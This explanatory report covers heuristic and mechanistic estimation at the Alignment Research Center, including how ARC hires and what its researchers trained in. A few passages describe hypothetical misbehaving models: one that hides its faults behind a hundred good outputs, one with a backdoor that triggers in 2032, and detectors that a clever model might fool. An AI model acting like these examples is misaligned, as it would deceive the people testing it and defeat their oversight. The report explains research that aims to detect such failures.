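# The mathematical backgrounds of researchers who work on heuristic estimation

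## What is heuristic estimation, and who works on it?

Heuristic estimation means approximating a mathematical quantity by reasoning about how it arises, instead of proving the answer or averaging over random examples. The quantity might be the number of primes of some kind below a million, the chance that a random logical formula has a solution, or the share of inputs on which a neural network does something dangerous. Mathematicians and physicists have long made such estimates informally. The effort to turn this practice into a theory, and then into algorithms that work on neural networks, is recent and small. Most of it has happened at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests.

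### The presumption of independence

Suppose we want to estimate the share of whole numbers that are divisible by both 4 and 6. A quarter of all numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6, so a person who knows nothing about how the two conditions relate will multiply and guess 1/24. The right answer is 1/12, and the guess is too low because both conditions require an even number. Half of all numbers are even, and among those, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, so the corrected estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12.

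Both rounds of multiplication rely on what Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the presumption of independence. The default guess for two quantities X and Y is that the average of their product equals the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], until somebody gives a reason to think X and Y are related. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating this idea in essentially the same form. A heuristic argument, in their sense, is an ordinary deduction except that some of its steps are defaults of this kind. Those steps are defeasible, meaning that a later argument can overturn them.

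Their examples come from many fields. One is the twin prime conjecture. Another is a frictionless pool table with 15 balls, all starting on the left half and moving at one metre per second in random directions. Nobody can track exactly how the joint distribution of 15 colliding balls changes, but the calculation is easy if one treats the balls as independent. Within twenty seconds, each ball is then about equally likely to be on either side, so the chance that most of them are on the left is 50%. A third example is whether any input to SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles one string of 256 bits into another, produces all zeros. There are far too many inputs to try. Treating the output bits as independent and unbiased, and different inputs as unrelated, gives a probability of about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, that at least one does.

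### Why AI safety researchers want such estimates

The usual way to find out how often a neural network fails is to run it on random inputs and count the failures. This works badly when failures are rare. Eric Neyman, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, gave an example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). A "catastrophe detector", a second program that checks a model's output, flags the output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, and inspection of the model shows that the conditions are independent. If each condition holds with probability one in a million, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and random testing would need roughly 10¹⁸ inputs to detect one. Somebody who knows the structure can instead estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about a million samples apiece, and multiply the three estimates.

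Neyman calls the example simplistic, and nobody expects a real network to split into three simple conditions. He expects the relevant structure to be too complicated for people to follow. The aim is therefore an explanation in some formal language, possibly as long as the network itself, that an algorithm would use to compute the estimate. Most other research on the inside of neural networks aims for a partial explanation that people can understand.

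A failure with probability 10⁻¹⁸ may still be dangerous, because that probability depends on which inputs the tester draws. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton, another ARC researcher, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The failure almost never appears on today's test inputs, but it may appear everywhere in 2032. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of such a failure from the model's internals and then train the model to lower the estimate. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer, a physicist at ARC, describes the plan as tracking structure as it enters the network during training, giving it to an estimator as advice, estimating the chance of catastrophe, and optimising the model against that estimate. The plan also needs a detector that a clever model cannot fool,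 a separate problem that Neyman mostly sets aside.

### From an argument to an estimator

Mathematicians have a clear idea of what it means to formalise a proof. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and reports that the statement is proved, that it is disproved, or that the proof is invalid. Christiano and colleagues wanted the equivalent for heuristic arguments. Their heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value.

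A heuristic estimator differs from a proof checker in two ways. It always gives a number, even with no arguments, whereas a proof checker confirms nothing until it gets a valid proof. It also takes a set of arguments, because any one of them can be overturned. If Alice has a reason to think the answer is high and Bob has a reason to think it is low, the estimator has to weigh both. A proof checker doesn't have to weigh arguments, because one valid proof settles the question.

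It is easy to write down a bad estimator, such as one that always gives the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The product AB then lies between 0 and 1, so the estimator gives 1/2, and it gives 1/2 for A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) for the same reason. Exactly one of these four products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2. A sensible estimator would give 1/4 for each.

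The 2022 paper therefore lists properties that a good estimator should have. Its guess for a constant should be that constant, and its guess for a sum should be the sum of its guesses. It should respect proofs, and its guess should not depend on irrelevant arguments or on the order or repetition of arguments. Where the arguments don't link two quantities, it should presume independence. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their main open problem was to find one that accepts the arguments mathematicians find convincing without also accepting spurious ones. They did not require every valid argument to bring the guess closer to the truth, because they think even an ideal estimator would lack this property.

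### Mechanistic estimates and the contest with sampling

ARC's more recent work uses the term "mechanistic estimate" for an estimate deduced from the structure of a computation. Its researchers say they have no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example in *Competing with sampling* makes the idea fairly clear. A network takes inputs of n bits, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. A crude heuristic argument puts its average output at 0 and gives no other information about it. Someone then runs the network on 100 inputs, and it returns 1 each time. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further argument counts the 100 outputs it has computed and leaves all the others at their default of 0, so its estimate is 100/2ⁿ, which is less than one ten-trillionth when n = 50.

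This estimate looks unreasonable, and it is very wrong if the network really does always return 1. Alignment Research Center researchers believe that in such a case a short explanation exists, and that the estimator should answer 1 once it has that explanation. They don't rely on the outputs alone because a model hiding its faults would also produce a hundred good outputs in a row.

Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, states this as a rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour looks like the behaviour one has seen. The rule covers the parts of a network as well as the whole, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 inputs is not evidence of a correlation in general. Randomness is still allowed. Winer's example is estimating the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd. One person uses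 sampling, checking m numbers at random and dividing their total score by m. A second person makes a mechanistic estimate, which checks the same numbers but divides their total by 2³⁰ instead, because the unchecked numbers keep their default score of zero.

Random draws are usually representative, which is why sampling is so hard to beat, and a method that may never treat them as representative seems to give up a great deal. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that it need not lose anything. For any kind of network there should be a mechanistic estimator, and for any particular network of that kind an explanation not much longer than the list of its weights, such that the estimator with the explanation is at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time. A tolerance ε sets both limits:

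- **Time:** the estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- **Error:** its squared error may be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what the average of 1/ε² random runs would achieve.

For ε = 0.01, that means the time of about 10,000 runs and a squared error of at most 1/10,000 of the variance.

Neyman himself points out that, as the statement stands, the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC fixes this by asking for a family of estimates. Part of the network's input becomes a "context", and the estimator has to do well on average over random contexts, using the same explanation for all of them.

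Neyman supports this claim with the example of a circuit that has 100 input bits. A naive calculation puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling would detect the gap after about 10,000 draws. The gap is too big to be chance over 2^100 possible inputs, so something in the circuit must cause it. Some gates may reuse the same inputs, in which case the explanation can point to the resulting correlations. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the output happens to average 0.49 over their 1,024 possible settings. In that case the explanation identifies the bits that matter, and the estimator checks the 1,024 cases.

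The second possibility also shows why the principle is only that a mechanistic estimate can match sampling. If there is time to check 512 of the 1,024 cases, the mechanistic estimate is only a little better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure.

So far the evidence comes mainly from networks without that structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that beats sampling, both in theory and in experiments, on simple networks with random weights. Less has been shown for trained networks. In June 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem that involves identifying structure and feeding it to an estimator.

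### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano announced ARC on 27 April 2021 in *Announcing the alignment research center*. He had led alignment research at OpenAI since 2017, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and had contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He has a doctorate in statistical learning theory from the University of California, Berkeley. When ARC advertised for researchers in early 2022, in *ARC is hiring!*, it had two, Christiano and Mark Xu.

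The Alignment Research Center worked on eliciting latent knowledge before it worked on estimation. *ARC's first technical report*, from December 2021, introduced this as the problem of how to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the standard example, a machine learning system predicts that security cameras will show a diamond in a vault over the next hour. The prediction looks the same whether the diamond will be there or somebody will have tampered with the cameras.

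The link to heuristic arguments came in late 2022, around the time of the paper on the presumption of independence. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed to separate the two cases by the mechanism behind the prediction. If one had an explanation of why the model normally predicts a diamond, one could flag the occasions when it makes the same prediction for a different reason. That required some formal notion of an explanation, and heuristic arguments were the candidate. (In 2026 Winer reported that the anomaly-detection idea was mostly on the back burner and that nobody had turned it into a well-defined conjecture.)

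Over the next two years, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried several approaches, which Hilton surveyed in October 2024 in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. They were a measure of how good an explanation is, theoretical results on hidden backdoors in models, and an empirical study of rare outputs in small language models. In that study, a method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than naive sampling but no better than searching for inputs that trigger the rare behaviour. According to Neyman, ARC had no benchmark in this period for deciding whether a method was good enough. In 2025 it adopted the benchmark of beating random sampling, and he thought its progress that year was the fastest since he first arrived as an intern in 2022.

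Christiano spent part of this time away from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), working on the evaluation of AI models for the US government at the AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. A September 2026 copy of ARC's staff page lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer. Neither of Christiano's 2022 co-authors is among them. ARC also incubated the evaluation group METR under the name ARC Evals, according to its page *Paul Christiano*. METR is now a separate organisation and does not work on heuristic estimation.

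On his return, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He describes two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He supports going ahead anyway because ARC is a backup. He guesses there is a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he expects that if ARC's bet is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (November 2026) reports that he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

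### Why one kind of mathematics is not enough

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a reputation among AI safety groups for being unusually theoretical, as a visitor noted in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). This is partly because its researchers reject an algorithm as soon as they can tell a plausible story about how it would eventually break down, so they can discard most ideas on paper without writing code. ARC concedes that this approach may miss strategies that depend on empirical facts about real networks.

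Work on heuristic estimation draws on several disciplines because the presumption of independence is only a starting point, and the corrections to it differ from one kind of object to the next. Estimating how many primes fall in a range requires knowing which divisibility facts violate independence. In a logical circuit, independence fails when gates share inputs. In a wide random network, the neurons are nearly but not quite independent. Wu and colleagues correct for the remaining dependence with cumulants and Hermite expansions, which are tools from probability, and use terms from statistical physics to describe the kind of average they take. The underlying conjecture, that a result too surprising to be chance must have a structural explanation, is called the no-coincidence principle, and Christiano thinks that most working mathematicians and physicists already hold some version of it.

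Winer sees a practical advantage in this, because each academic community understands some class of functions well and ARC can assign its estimation problems accordingly. One person might extend the work on simple networks to transformers (the design behind current language models), another might take Turing machines, and a third might take an object from condensed matter physics.

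## What training did the Alignment Research Center ask for?

ARC works on problems from several branches of mathematics and physics, but its job postings have rarely named those branches. It has asked for strong general training in mathematics, computer science or (from 2023) physics, and has used sample problems, tests and trial periods to find out who could do the work. As its research changed, it began to look for more theoretical training in candidates.

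### Algorithms and counterexamples, 2021–2022

The Alignment Research Center advertised for researchers on 14 December 2021, the same day it released its report on eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano and Xu hoped to hire one or two more researchers in early 2022. ARC's research did not yet focus on heuristic estimation.

Above all, the Alignment Research Center wanted people who would enjoy proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in its report. An algorithm here is a way of training an AI to report honestly what it knows, and a counterexample is a plausible situation in which an AI trained that way would still mislead people.

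The Alignment Research Center also said that creative people would be an especially good fit, and applicants could show creativity with their own ideas about the report's problem, even ones that had failed. It also valued experience designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and long thought about alignment, especially of very powerful systems. ARC required none of these, and people with no research background or who did research in another field could apply.

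ARC said it wanted broad knowledge because it often drew its test cases and counterexamples from mathematics and computer science. Someone trying to break a proposal needs many kinds of computation to test it on, so knowing a little about many areas probably helped more than knowing one theory deeply.

In January 2022 ARC added internships of one to three months, at $15,000 a month, for undergraduates, graduate students and people thinking of changing careers. Full-time salaries ran from $150,000 to $400,000 a year. ARC at first selected candidates through a series of one- or two-hour interviews, followed by a paid day of sample work. It soon cut this to one two-hour remote interview and a day at its office. It preferred a longer trial where possible, but accepted that many people could not manage one.

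### More theory in 2023

In June 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said in *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* that it now had a greater need for people with a strong theoretical background, "in math, physics or computer science ...". Its work on heuristic arguments had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science (the mathematical study of what computers can do, and how efficiently). ARC wanted people trained to work on those problems, whether or not they had worked on AI alignment.

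ARC had not required alignment research in 2021 either, but it had counted having thought about alignment for a long time as an advantage. In 2023 it no longer listed that advantage, and it still welcomed applicants without a research record.

ARC told applicants that the best way to judge whether they could contribute was to look at its open problems, and it gave examples ranging from precise to informal. The most precise were in pure mathematics. One was matrix completion, which involves filling in the missing entries in a grid of numbers so that the whole grid has a required property. ARC warned that these problems were unusually difficult, and it had chosen them for prizes because they were self-contained. An example at the informal end was a blog post about how to identify "gliders" in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Gliders are small patterns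 that travel across the grid.

A lot of the research fell between these extremes. ARC's example was cumulant propagation, a method in the 2022 paper for following a distribution through a computation step by step, tracking its average, covariances and some higher-order statistics. The method had known faults, and ARC wanted them fixed. That task is harder to specify than a matrix problem, because part of the job is deciding what a satisfactory fix would look like.

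ARC compared the daily work to academic research in pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. A team member would spend most of the time working alone on a small piece of a larger problem and talk to an adviser perhaps twice a week. The staff also spent a significant part of their time discussing which problems were worth working on, and ARC wanted new people to join these discussions. ARC had only three permanent theory researchers (Christiano, Xu and Hilton) and up to three temporary ones at a time.

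The Alignment Research Center also placed this research between formal proof and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into a program that people can understand. A machine could check a formal heuristic argument, as it can a proof, but the argument would be open to revision, like the findings of interpretability. ARC pointed out that interpretability researchers define central ideas such as a "feature" only informally, and it hoped to make the field more rigorous. This helps explain why it was looking for mathematicians, who spend much of their training replacing informal ideas with exact definitions.

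One reader of the notice objected that the 2022 paper listed open problems without showing that solving them would be useful or interesting, and discussed uses in machine learning only in a short final appendix. On this view, a mathematician who gave up other work to join ARC would be trusting a vision that ARC had not yet explained. An ARC researcher replied that the complaint was reasonable. The researcher said ARC had concentrated on finding an estimator because it thought that was the main technical risk, but now that it was hiring again, it owed people a better explanation of why an estimator would matter.

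### Tests, visits and the expected odds

In 2023, ARC first gave candidates a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, then a 30-minute call on non-technical matters, and then a day of interviews at the office. It paid candidates for their time where it could, and aimed to decide within six weeks of an application.

The puzzles varied in difficulty, but ARC described them as generally easier than problems in mathematical olympiads, which are competitions for gifted school students, and within reach of graduates with a relevant background. ARC said it ultimately cared about research ability rather than skill at solving self-contained problems under time pressure. It said research ability is very hard to assess, so it also considered other evidence, such as a candidate's research record.

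Visits of one to three months let ARC test more directly whether researchers suited a full-time job. ARC expected to ask around half of the visitors to stay, but this was a forecast made when its theory team was small, not a measured success rate. Candidates could skip the visit only if they had a research record that ARC could easily judge from outside. For everyone else, work during the visit counted for more than a degree in any particular field.

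### The pause and the present notice

In January 2024 the Alignment Research Center paused hiring and said it expected to resume in the second half of the year. People could still express interest, but ARC did not plan to process their applications before then.

A 2025 posting, which survives in a copy listed on a job board as Weekday's *Researcher*, repeats the 2023 explanation almost word for word, but now describes the research as having run into concrete problems in "mathematics, theoretical computer science and machine learning". A summary on the Effective Altruism opportunities board lists the same three fields. ARC had by then published its experiments on rare outputs of language models, and the posting included that study among ARC's recent work, so the change probably reflects a period when ARC was working more with real networks.

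On its November 2026 hiring page, whose wording dates back to at least April 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still described experience with machine learning experiments as a plus but not necessary for a strong application. ARC also wrote that most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background, for example in mathematics, physics or computer science, the same examples it gave in 2023.

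The bigger change was in how people join. In early 2022 ARC would arrange a long trial when convenient, but by 2025 this was the normal way to join. ARC now offers visiting posts year-round, typically for ten weeks, and most of its team members started in one. It still considers people directly for permanent posts but sets a much higher bar for them.

### What ARC ranks as essential

The most detailed statement of what ARC wants comes from MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* describes the 2026 stream, in which ARC researchers supervise fellows, and ranks ARC's criteria.

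| Rank | What ARC looks for in a fellow |
|---|---|
| Essential | Mathematical maturity, and a background in mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university |
| Essential | Good communication about technical topics |
| Essential | Interest in ARC's wider research agenda, and possible interest in joining full-time by September 2027 |
| Preferred | Ability to do productive research without a formal problem statement |
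| Preferred | Willingness to work from the Berkeley office |
| Optional | Background in machine-learning theory, theoretical computer science or both |
| Optional | Basic engineering, such as running experiments on small neural networks |

Mathematicians often use the phrase "mathematical maturity" for a skill that is hard to test. Roughly, a person has it if they can understand an unfamiliar definition, see what follows from it, and notice when an argument has a gap. It comes from practice with proofs in almost any area, so a student of algebra may have as much of it as a student of probability. ARC sets the level at that of a strong undergraduate, so it does not ask fellows for a doctorate or a published paper.

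ARC preferred candidates who could work without a formal problem statement, an ability that may be harder to find. Undergraduates mostly solve problems that somebody else has stated exactly, but ARC's problems often lack an exact statement. For example, ARC has not defined its term "mechanistic". Someone who can start only once a question is precise would have to wait for a colleague to make it precise, which is some of the hardest work.

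According to MATS, most of the projects are theoretical. Fellows may design methods for mechanistic estimation, for example of a simple network's average output, or look for counterexamples to others' methods. Some may study what whole classes of approaches can and cannot achieve. Fewer projects involve running a proposed algorithm to check how well it performs, or address the more philosophical question of how such methods could help produce an aligned AI. Five years after its 2021 notice, ARC was still asking for algorithms and counterexamples, but it now wanted algorithms for estimating what a model will do instead of ones for training a model to be honest.

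### The fields that ARC did not name

ARC did not ask for analytic number theory, probability or statistical physics by name in any of these notices, although all three are relevant to the estimation problems it studies. Theoretical computer science is the only specialism that recurs, appearing in 2023 and 2025 as a source of concrete problems and in the MATS criteria as an optional extra alongside machine-learning theory.

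Some of the missing subjects appear on the same pages, but not as training ARC asked for. The MATS page mentions "statistical physics" in a mentor's biography, to describe the training of somebody ARC had already hired. An earlier MATS page mentions algebraic number theory in the same way. The 2023 notice involves probability through cumulant propagation, but ARC asked for somebody who could fix the method and did not say what that person should have studied.

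ARC's job notices may have left out specialties it would have welcomed, such as probability. Employers keep job notices broad so as not to put good people off, and a small organisation that can hire only a few people a year has particular reason to. The notices also don't specify which kinds of puzzles were in the take-home test, and a test of mathematics and computer science could easily favour some specialists over others.

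The ranking in the MATS criteria is better evidence, because ARC named specialisms there and still put them last. ARC compares its own work to research in theoretical computer science, so if it treats a background in that subject as optional, it must think that capable people can learn what they need after they arrive. ARC also encourages fellows to work with outside researchers who have expertise it could use, which makes it less important for the staff to cover every field themselves.

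The research has also changed too quickly for a list of subfields to stay accurate. In June 2026 Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, said that much of what it then considered central was missing from the two most recent public accounts of its agenda, and that the change had happened over about the previous 15 months. A hiring notice written in 2023 for experts in matrix completion would have been out of date two years later. A general requirement for mathematical maturity stays accurate for longer but tells applicants less about what to study.

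### The search for an automation lead

ARC has also been looking for people to automate its mathematics. On its hiring page, it invites expressions of interest from automation engineers, who would use AI to carry out its research, but it calls the invitation tentative and gives no hiring date. When Christiano returned in 2026, he announced a definite search for an automation lead. He wrote that ARC's researchers were already using AI heavily, and that he wanted an engineer and project manager to build better tools, help ARC use AI more systematically, secure access to models and computing power, and generally get ARC to automate itself as fast as it could.

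The Effective Altruism opportunities board listed what appears to be this job, an automation lead in Berkeley with a deadline of 1 September 2026, although the listing does not name the employer. The person would build "scaffolds", software that gives an AI model tools and guides it through long tasks, for difficult mathematical research. They would also test new models systematically and decide with the researchers which parts of their work to automate first. The salary was $200,000 to $600,000, compared with $150,000 to $400,000 for researchers in the 2025 posting. The higher pay suggests that ARC expected a lot from the role, though some of the gap may only reflect what AI companies pay engineers.

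These duties imply a division of labour between AI and the researchers, though ARC has not published one. AI would do more and more of the technical work once a problem is clear enough to hand over, while the researchers would choose the problems and judge whether a solution answers the question they care about. Regularly testing new models makes sense if ARC expects this division to keep changing.

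Christiano's reasons for returning fit this reading. He thinks that even when AI is speeding up most things, its conceptual research and strategic judgement may remain poor, because training rewards work that looks good in the short term. People would then limit progress, and AI would be of limited help with ambitious projects that nobody had already organised. Patel describes a common hope that AI systems will solve alignment themselves during a period of very rapid progress. Christiano wants people to do much of the thinking beforehand, so that the AI systems have a well-organised project to work on.

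If he is right, the ability to turn a vague question into an exact one will stay valuable longer than skill with any particular technique. ARC already listed that ability above a background in theoretical computer science in its MATS criteria, but it may have had other reasons, since its problems were badly defined long before AI could help solve them.

It is unclear whether ARC has filled the post. Its staff page listed no automation lead on 20 September 2026, but the deadline had passed less than three weeks earlier. Christiano said in his announcement that ARC would open another hiring round for researchers within a few months, so ARC did not expect automation to end its need for people with mathematical training.

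## Which fields did the researchers come from?

ARC asked for mathematical maturity in its notices but didn't specify a branch of mathematics, and the people who joined came from many. The clearest sample is the six people who wrote its May 2026 paper on wide random networks, whose biographies MATS has published. Victor Lecomte has a doctorate from Stanford, where he worked on computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. Mike Winer comes from statistical physics. George Robinson was a doctoral student in algebraic number theory at Oxford. Jacob Hilton has a doctorate in set theory, and Paul Christiano has one in statistical learning theory, the study of when a pattern found in data will hold for new data. Wilson Wu had worked on other ways of explaining neural networks.

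The paper by Wu and colleagues has four joint first authors (Wu, Lecomte, Winer and Robinson) and two joint senior authors (Hilton and Christiano), so the credits don't show that any one field led the work. MATS describes none of the six as a probabilist, although the paper's main tools, cumulants and Hermite expansions, come from probability.

### Fifteen people by field

A wider count needs a rule about whom to include. The table below, which shows the position in September 2026, covers three groups:

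- people at ARC who co-wrote the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence, the 2025 study of rare outputs in language models, or ARC's two main publications on estimation methods from May 2026
- the research staff ARC listed in September 2026
- people ARC credited with research in the May 2026 network paper or in the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post about very small networks

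The count excludes people whom ARC thanked only for comments and academics who collaborated from university posts, such as the theoretical computer scientists Andrea Lincoln, Daniel Reichman and Scott Aaronson. It includes each person once, by field of study rather than later jobs. The information comes from the MATS biographies, the publications, and the personal pages of two visitors, Li and Stavrianos.

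| Person | Field of training | Highest known level | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Statistical learning theory | Doctorate, Berkeley | Founder; executive director in September 2026 |
| Mark Xu | Unknown | Unknown | Researcher by early 2022; co-author in 2022 |
| Eric Neyman | Theoretical computer science | Doctoral study, Columbia | Intern in 2022, later researcher; co-author in 2022 and 2026 |
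| Jacob Hilton | Set theory | Doctorate, Leeds | Formerly executive director; vice-president for research in 2026 |
| Victor Lecomte | Computational complexity | Doctorate, Stanford | Full-time researcher in September 2026 |
| Mike Winer | Statistical physics | Postdoctoral post | Collaborator, then full-time researcher in September 2026 |
| Wilson Wu | Unknown; earlier work in interpretability | Graduate fellowship | Full-time researcher in September 2026 |
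| George Robinson | Algebraic number theory | Doctoral study, Oxford | Researcher, then independent; co-author in 2026 |
| Gabriel Wu | Unknown | Undergraduate thesis | Former intern; co-author in 2025 and 2026 |
| David Matolcsi | Unknown | Unknown | Researcher, late 2023 to early 2025 |
| Jiawei Li | Computational complexity | Doctoral study, University of Texas at Austin | Visiting researcher, May to August 2025 |
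| Jacob Stavrianos | Mathematics and computer science | Master's study, Stanford | Credited in January 2026 |
| Zihao Chen | Unknown | Unknown | Credited in January 2026 |
| Michael Sklar | Unknown | Unknown | Credited in January 2026 |
| Ekene Ezeunala | Unknown | Unknown | Credited in May 2026 |

Eight of the fifteen researchers have a known field of study. Four trained in theoretical computer science, two in pure mathematics and one in physics, while Stavrianos combined mathematics with computer science. The four computer scientists include Christiano, whose subject overlaps with statistics and could be counted there under a stricter classification.

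The seven people whose fields are unknown could easily change the order. If all seven were pure mathematicians, mathematics would have nine people and theoretical computer science four. Including the three outside academics would instead increase theoretical computer science's lead, giving it seven of the eleven people with known fields. So the table supports the claim that theoretical computer science is the largest known group, but not that most of the people who have worked on heuristic estimation trained in it.

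The researchers' level of study is more surprising than their fields. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks MATS fellows for the background of a strong undergraduate, but seven of the eight people whose field is known had reached at least doctoral study. The count is partly skewed because permanent staff have biographies on the MATS pages, while short-term visitors often don't. Gabriel Wu is an exception. He co-wrote the study of rare outputs, which ARC called its first empirical paper, and wrote an undergraduate thesis on ARC's methods.

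### How the staff lists changed

In June 2023, ARC's permanent theory researchers were Christiano, Xu and Hilton. An undated MATS page from Hilton's time as executive director lists six mentors from ARC: Hilton, Neyman, Robinson, Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer. It describes Winer as a research collaborator.

A later MATS page describes Robinson as an independent researcher, formerly of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), who hopes to lead a group in London working on the same agenda. Hilton has become vice-president for research. The page for the Winter 2026 programme no longer includes Neyman or Robinson, and it adds Christiano as a mentor. The five ARC mentors on that page are the five people ARC listed as full-time researchers on 20 September 2026. That staff list has no section for outside collaborators.

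Departures on this scale can leave ARC with nobody from a particular field. When Robinson left, ARC lost the only number theorist among its known staff. Neyman is missing from the later lists, and Lecomte would have been the only theoretical computer scientist on them if Christiano had not returned. A claim such as "ARC employs a number theorist" may therefore become false within a month. Authorship is also a poor guide to current staff, since Robinson and Neyman were both named as authors on work that ARC released in May 2026, but neither was on the September list.

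### From set theory to half-spaces

Hilton's original field, set theory, is probably the furthest from neural networks. It deals with infinite collections and the axioms used to reason about them. After his doctorate at Leeds, Hilton worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, interpretability, and scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes as developers add data and computing power. He brought to his theoretical work at ARC practical experience of the systems that the theory was meant to explain.

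His published notes at ARC concern a problem in high-dimensional geometry. They accompany *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, a May 2026 post by Hilton, Robinson and six colleagues. Each of k random cuts passes through the centre of a sphere and removes everything on one side. The problem is to estimate what fraction of the sphere's surface remains after all the cuts. Each cut alone keeps half, so the presumption of independence gives 1/2ᵏ. The true answer for a particular set of cuts will differ, because two cuts at similar angles keep nearly the same half.

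Sampling would pick random points on the sphere and count how many survive. ARC's mechanistic method works with a function instead:

1. Start with the function that equals 1 everywhere on the sphere.
2. Multiply it by the next cut, a function that equals 1 on the side to keep and 0 on the other.
3. Replace the result with the polynomial of low degree that fits it best, so that the description stays short.
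4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every cut, then calculate the average of the final polynomial exactly.

The polynomials are hard to find quickly enough. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explained that the obvious method, ordinary linear regression, takes time that grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for sampling. For a tolerance ε of 0.01, that is about 100 million steps instead of 10,000, ignoring other factors. ARC eliminated this difference by building the polynomials from Hermite polynomials instead of ordinary powers.

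This work requires linear algebra, some high-dimensional geometry, and careful tracking of errors, but no set theory. Set theory may have helped indirectly. It is a branch of mathematical logic, and ARC's original idea of a heuristic estimator came from asking what would serve as a proof checker for arguments that are not proofs. A logician would find that question familiar. But Hilton was not an author of the 2022 paper that posed it, so his publications give little evidence that he joined ARC because of this connection.

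### Wilson Wu and interpretability

Wilson Wu's MATS biography lists research topics but no degree. Before joining ARC he worked on compact proofs and on applications of singular learning theory. A compact proof is a short proof, based on a network's weights, that the network achieves at least some level of accuracy. Checking every input would also prove this for a small network, but the proof would be enormous. Understanding how the network works makes a shorter proof possible. Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry to study how networks learn when many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour.

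Compact proofs are close to ARC's problem. In both areas, researchers reason from a network's structure to its average performance, and they treat a short calculation as a sign that somebody has understood the network. The main difference is that a proof must rule out every possible coincidence, whereas researchers making a mechanistic estimate may presume there are none. Someone who had worked on compact proofs would know how much work the guarantee can take, and would have good reason to try doing without it.

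Of the network paper's six authors, Wu had the earlier research topic most like ARC's. According to the paper, a US National Science Foundation graduate fellowship partly supported him, but that fellowship covers many sciences, so it doesn't show what he studied.

Wu's notes for ARC are heavily algebraic. In one set, he builds a general method on Gelfand pairs, a concept from representation theory, the branch of algebra that studies symmetry. The method covers both Hilton's half-spaces and random #3-SAT, the problem of counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a long list of random conditions, each involving three variables. A second set deals with the permanent of a random matrix. The permanent is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs, and it is much harder to calculate. Its symmetry doesn't quite fit the Gelfand-pair framework, so Wu had to treat it separately.

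He also became one of ARC's public representatives. In June 2026, Hilton, Christiano and Wu invited outsiders to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks, offering at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

### Mark Xu and the visitors

Mark Xu joined ARC before any of the others except Christiano, and he co-wrote the 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues. That paper lists his affiliation but not his training, so this report counts his field as unknown.

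The visitors and collaborators are even harder to classify. Stavrianos's CV lists an intended major in mathematics at Stanford and a master's course in computer science taken alongside it. Before university he worked on a problem in combinatorics about colouring the points of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. He also did a student research project on AI alignment in 2021, before ARC credited him with work on the subject. The table lists no field for Chen, Sklar or Ezeunala, but ARC recorded what each of them did.

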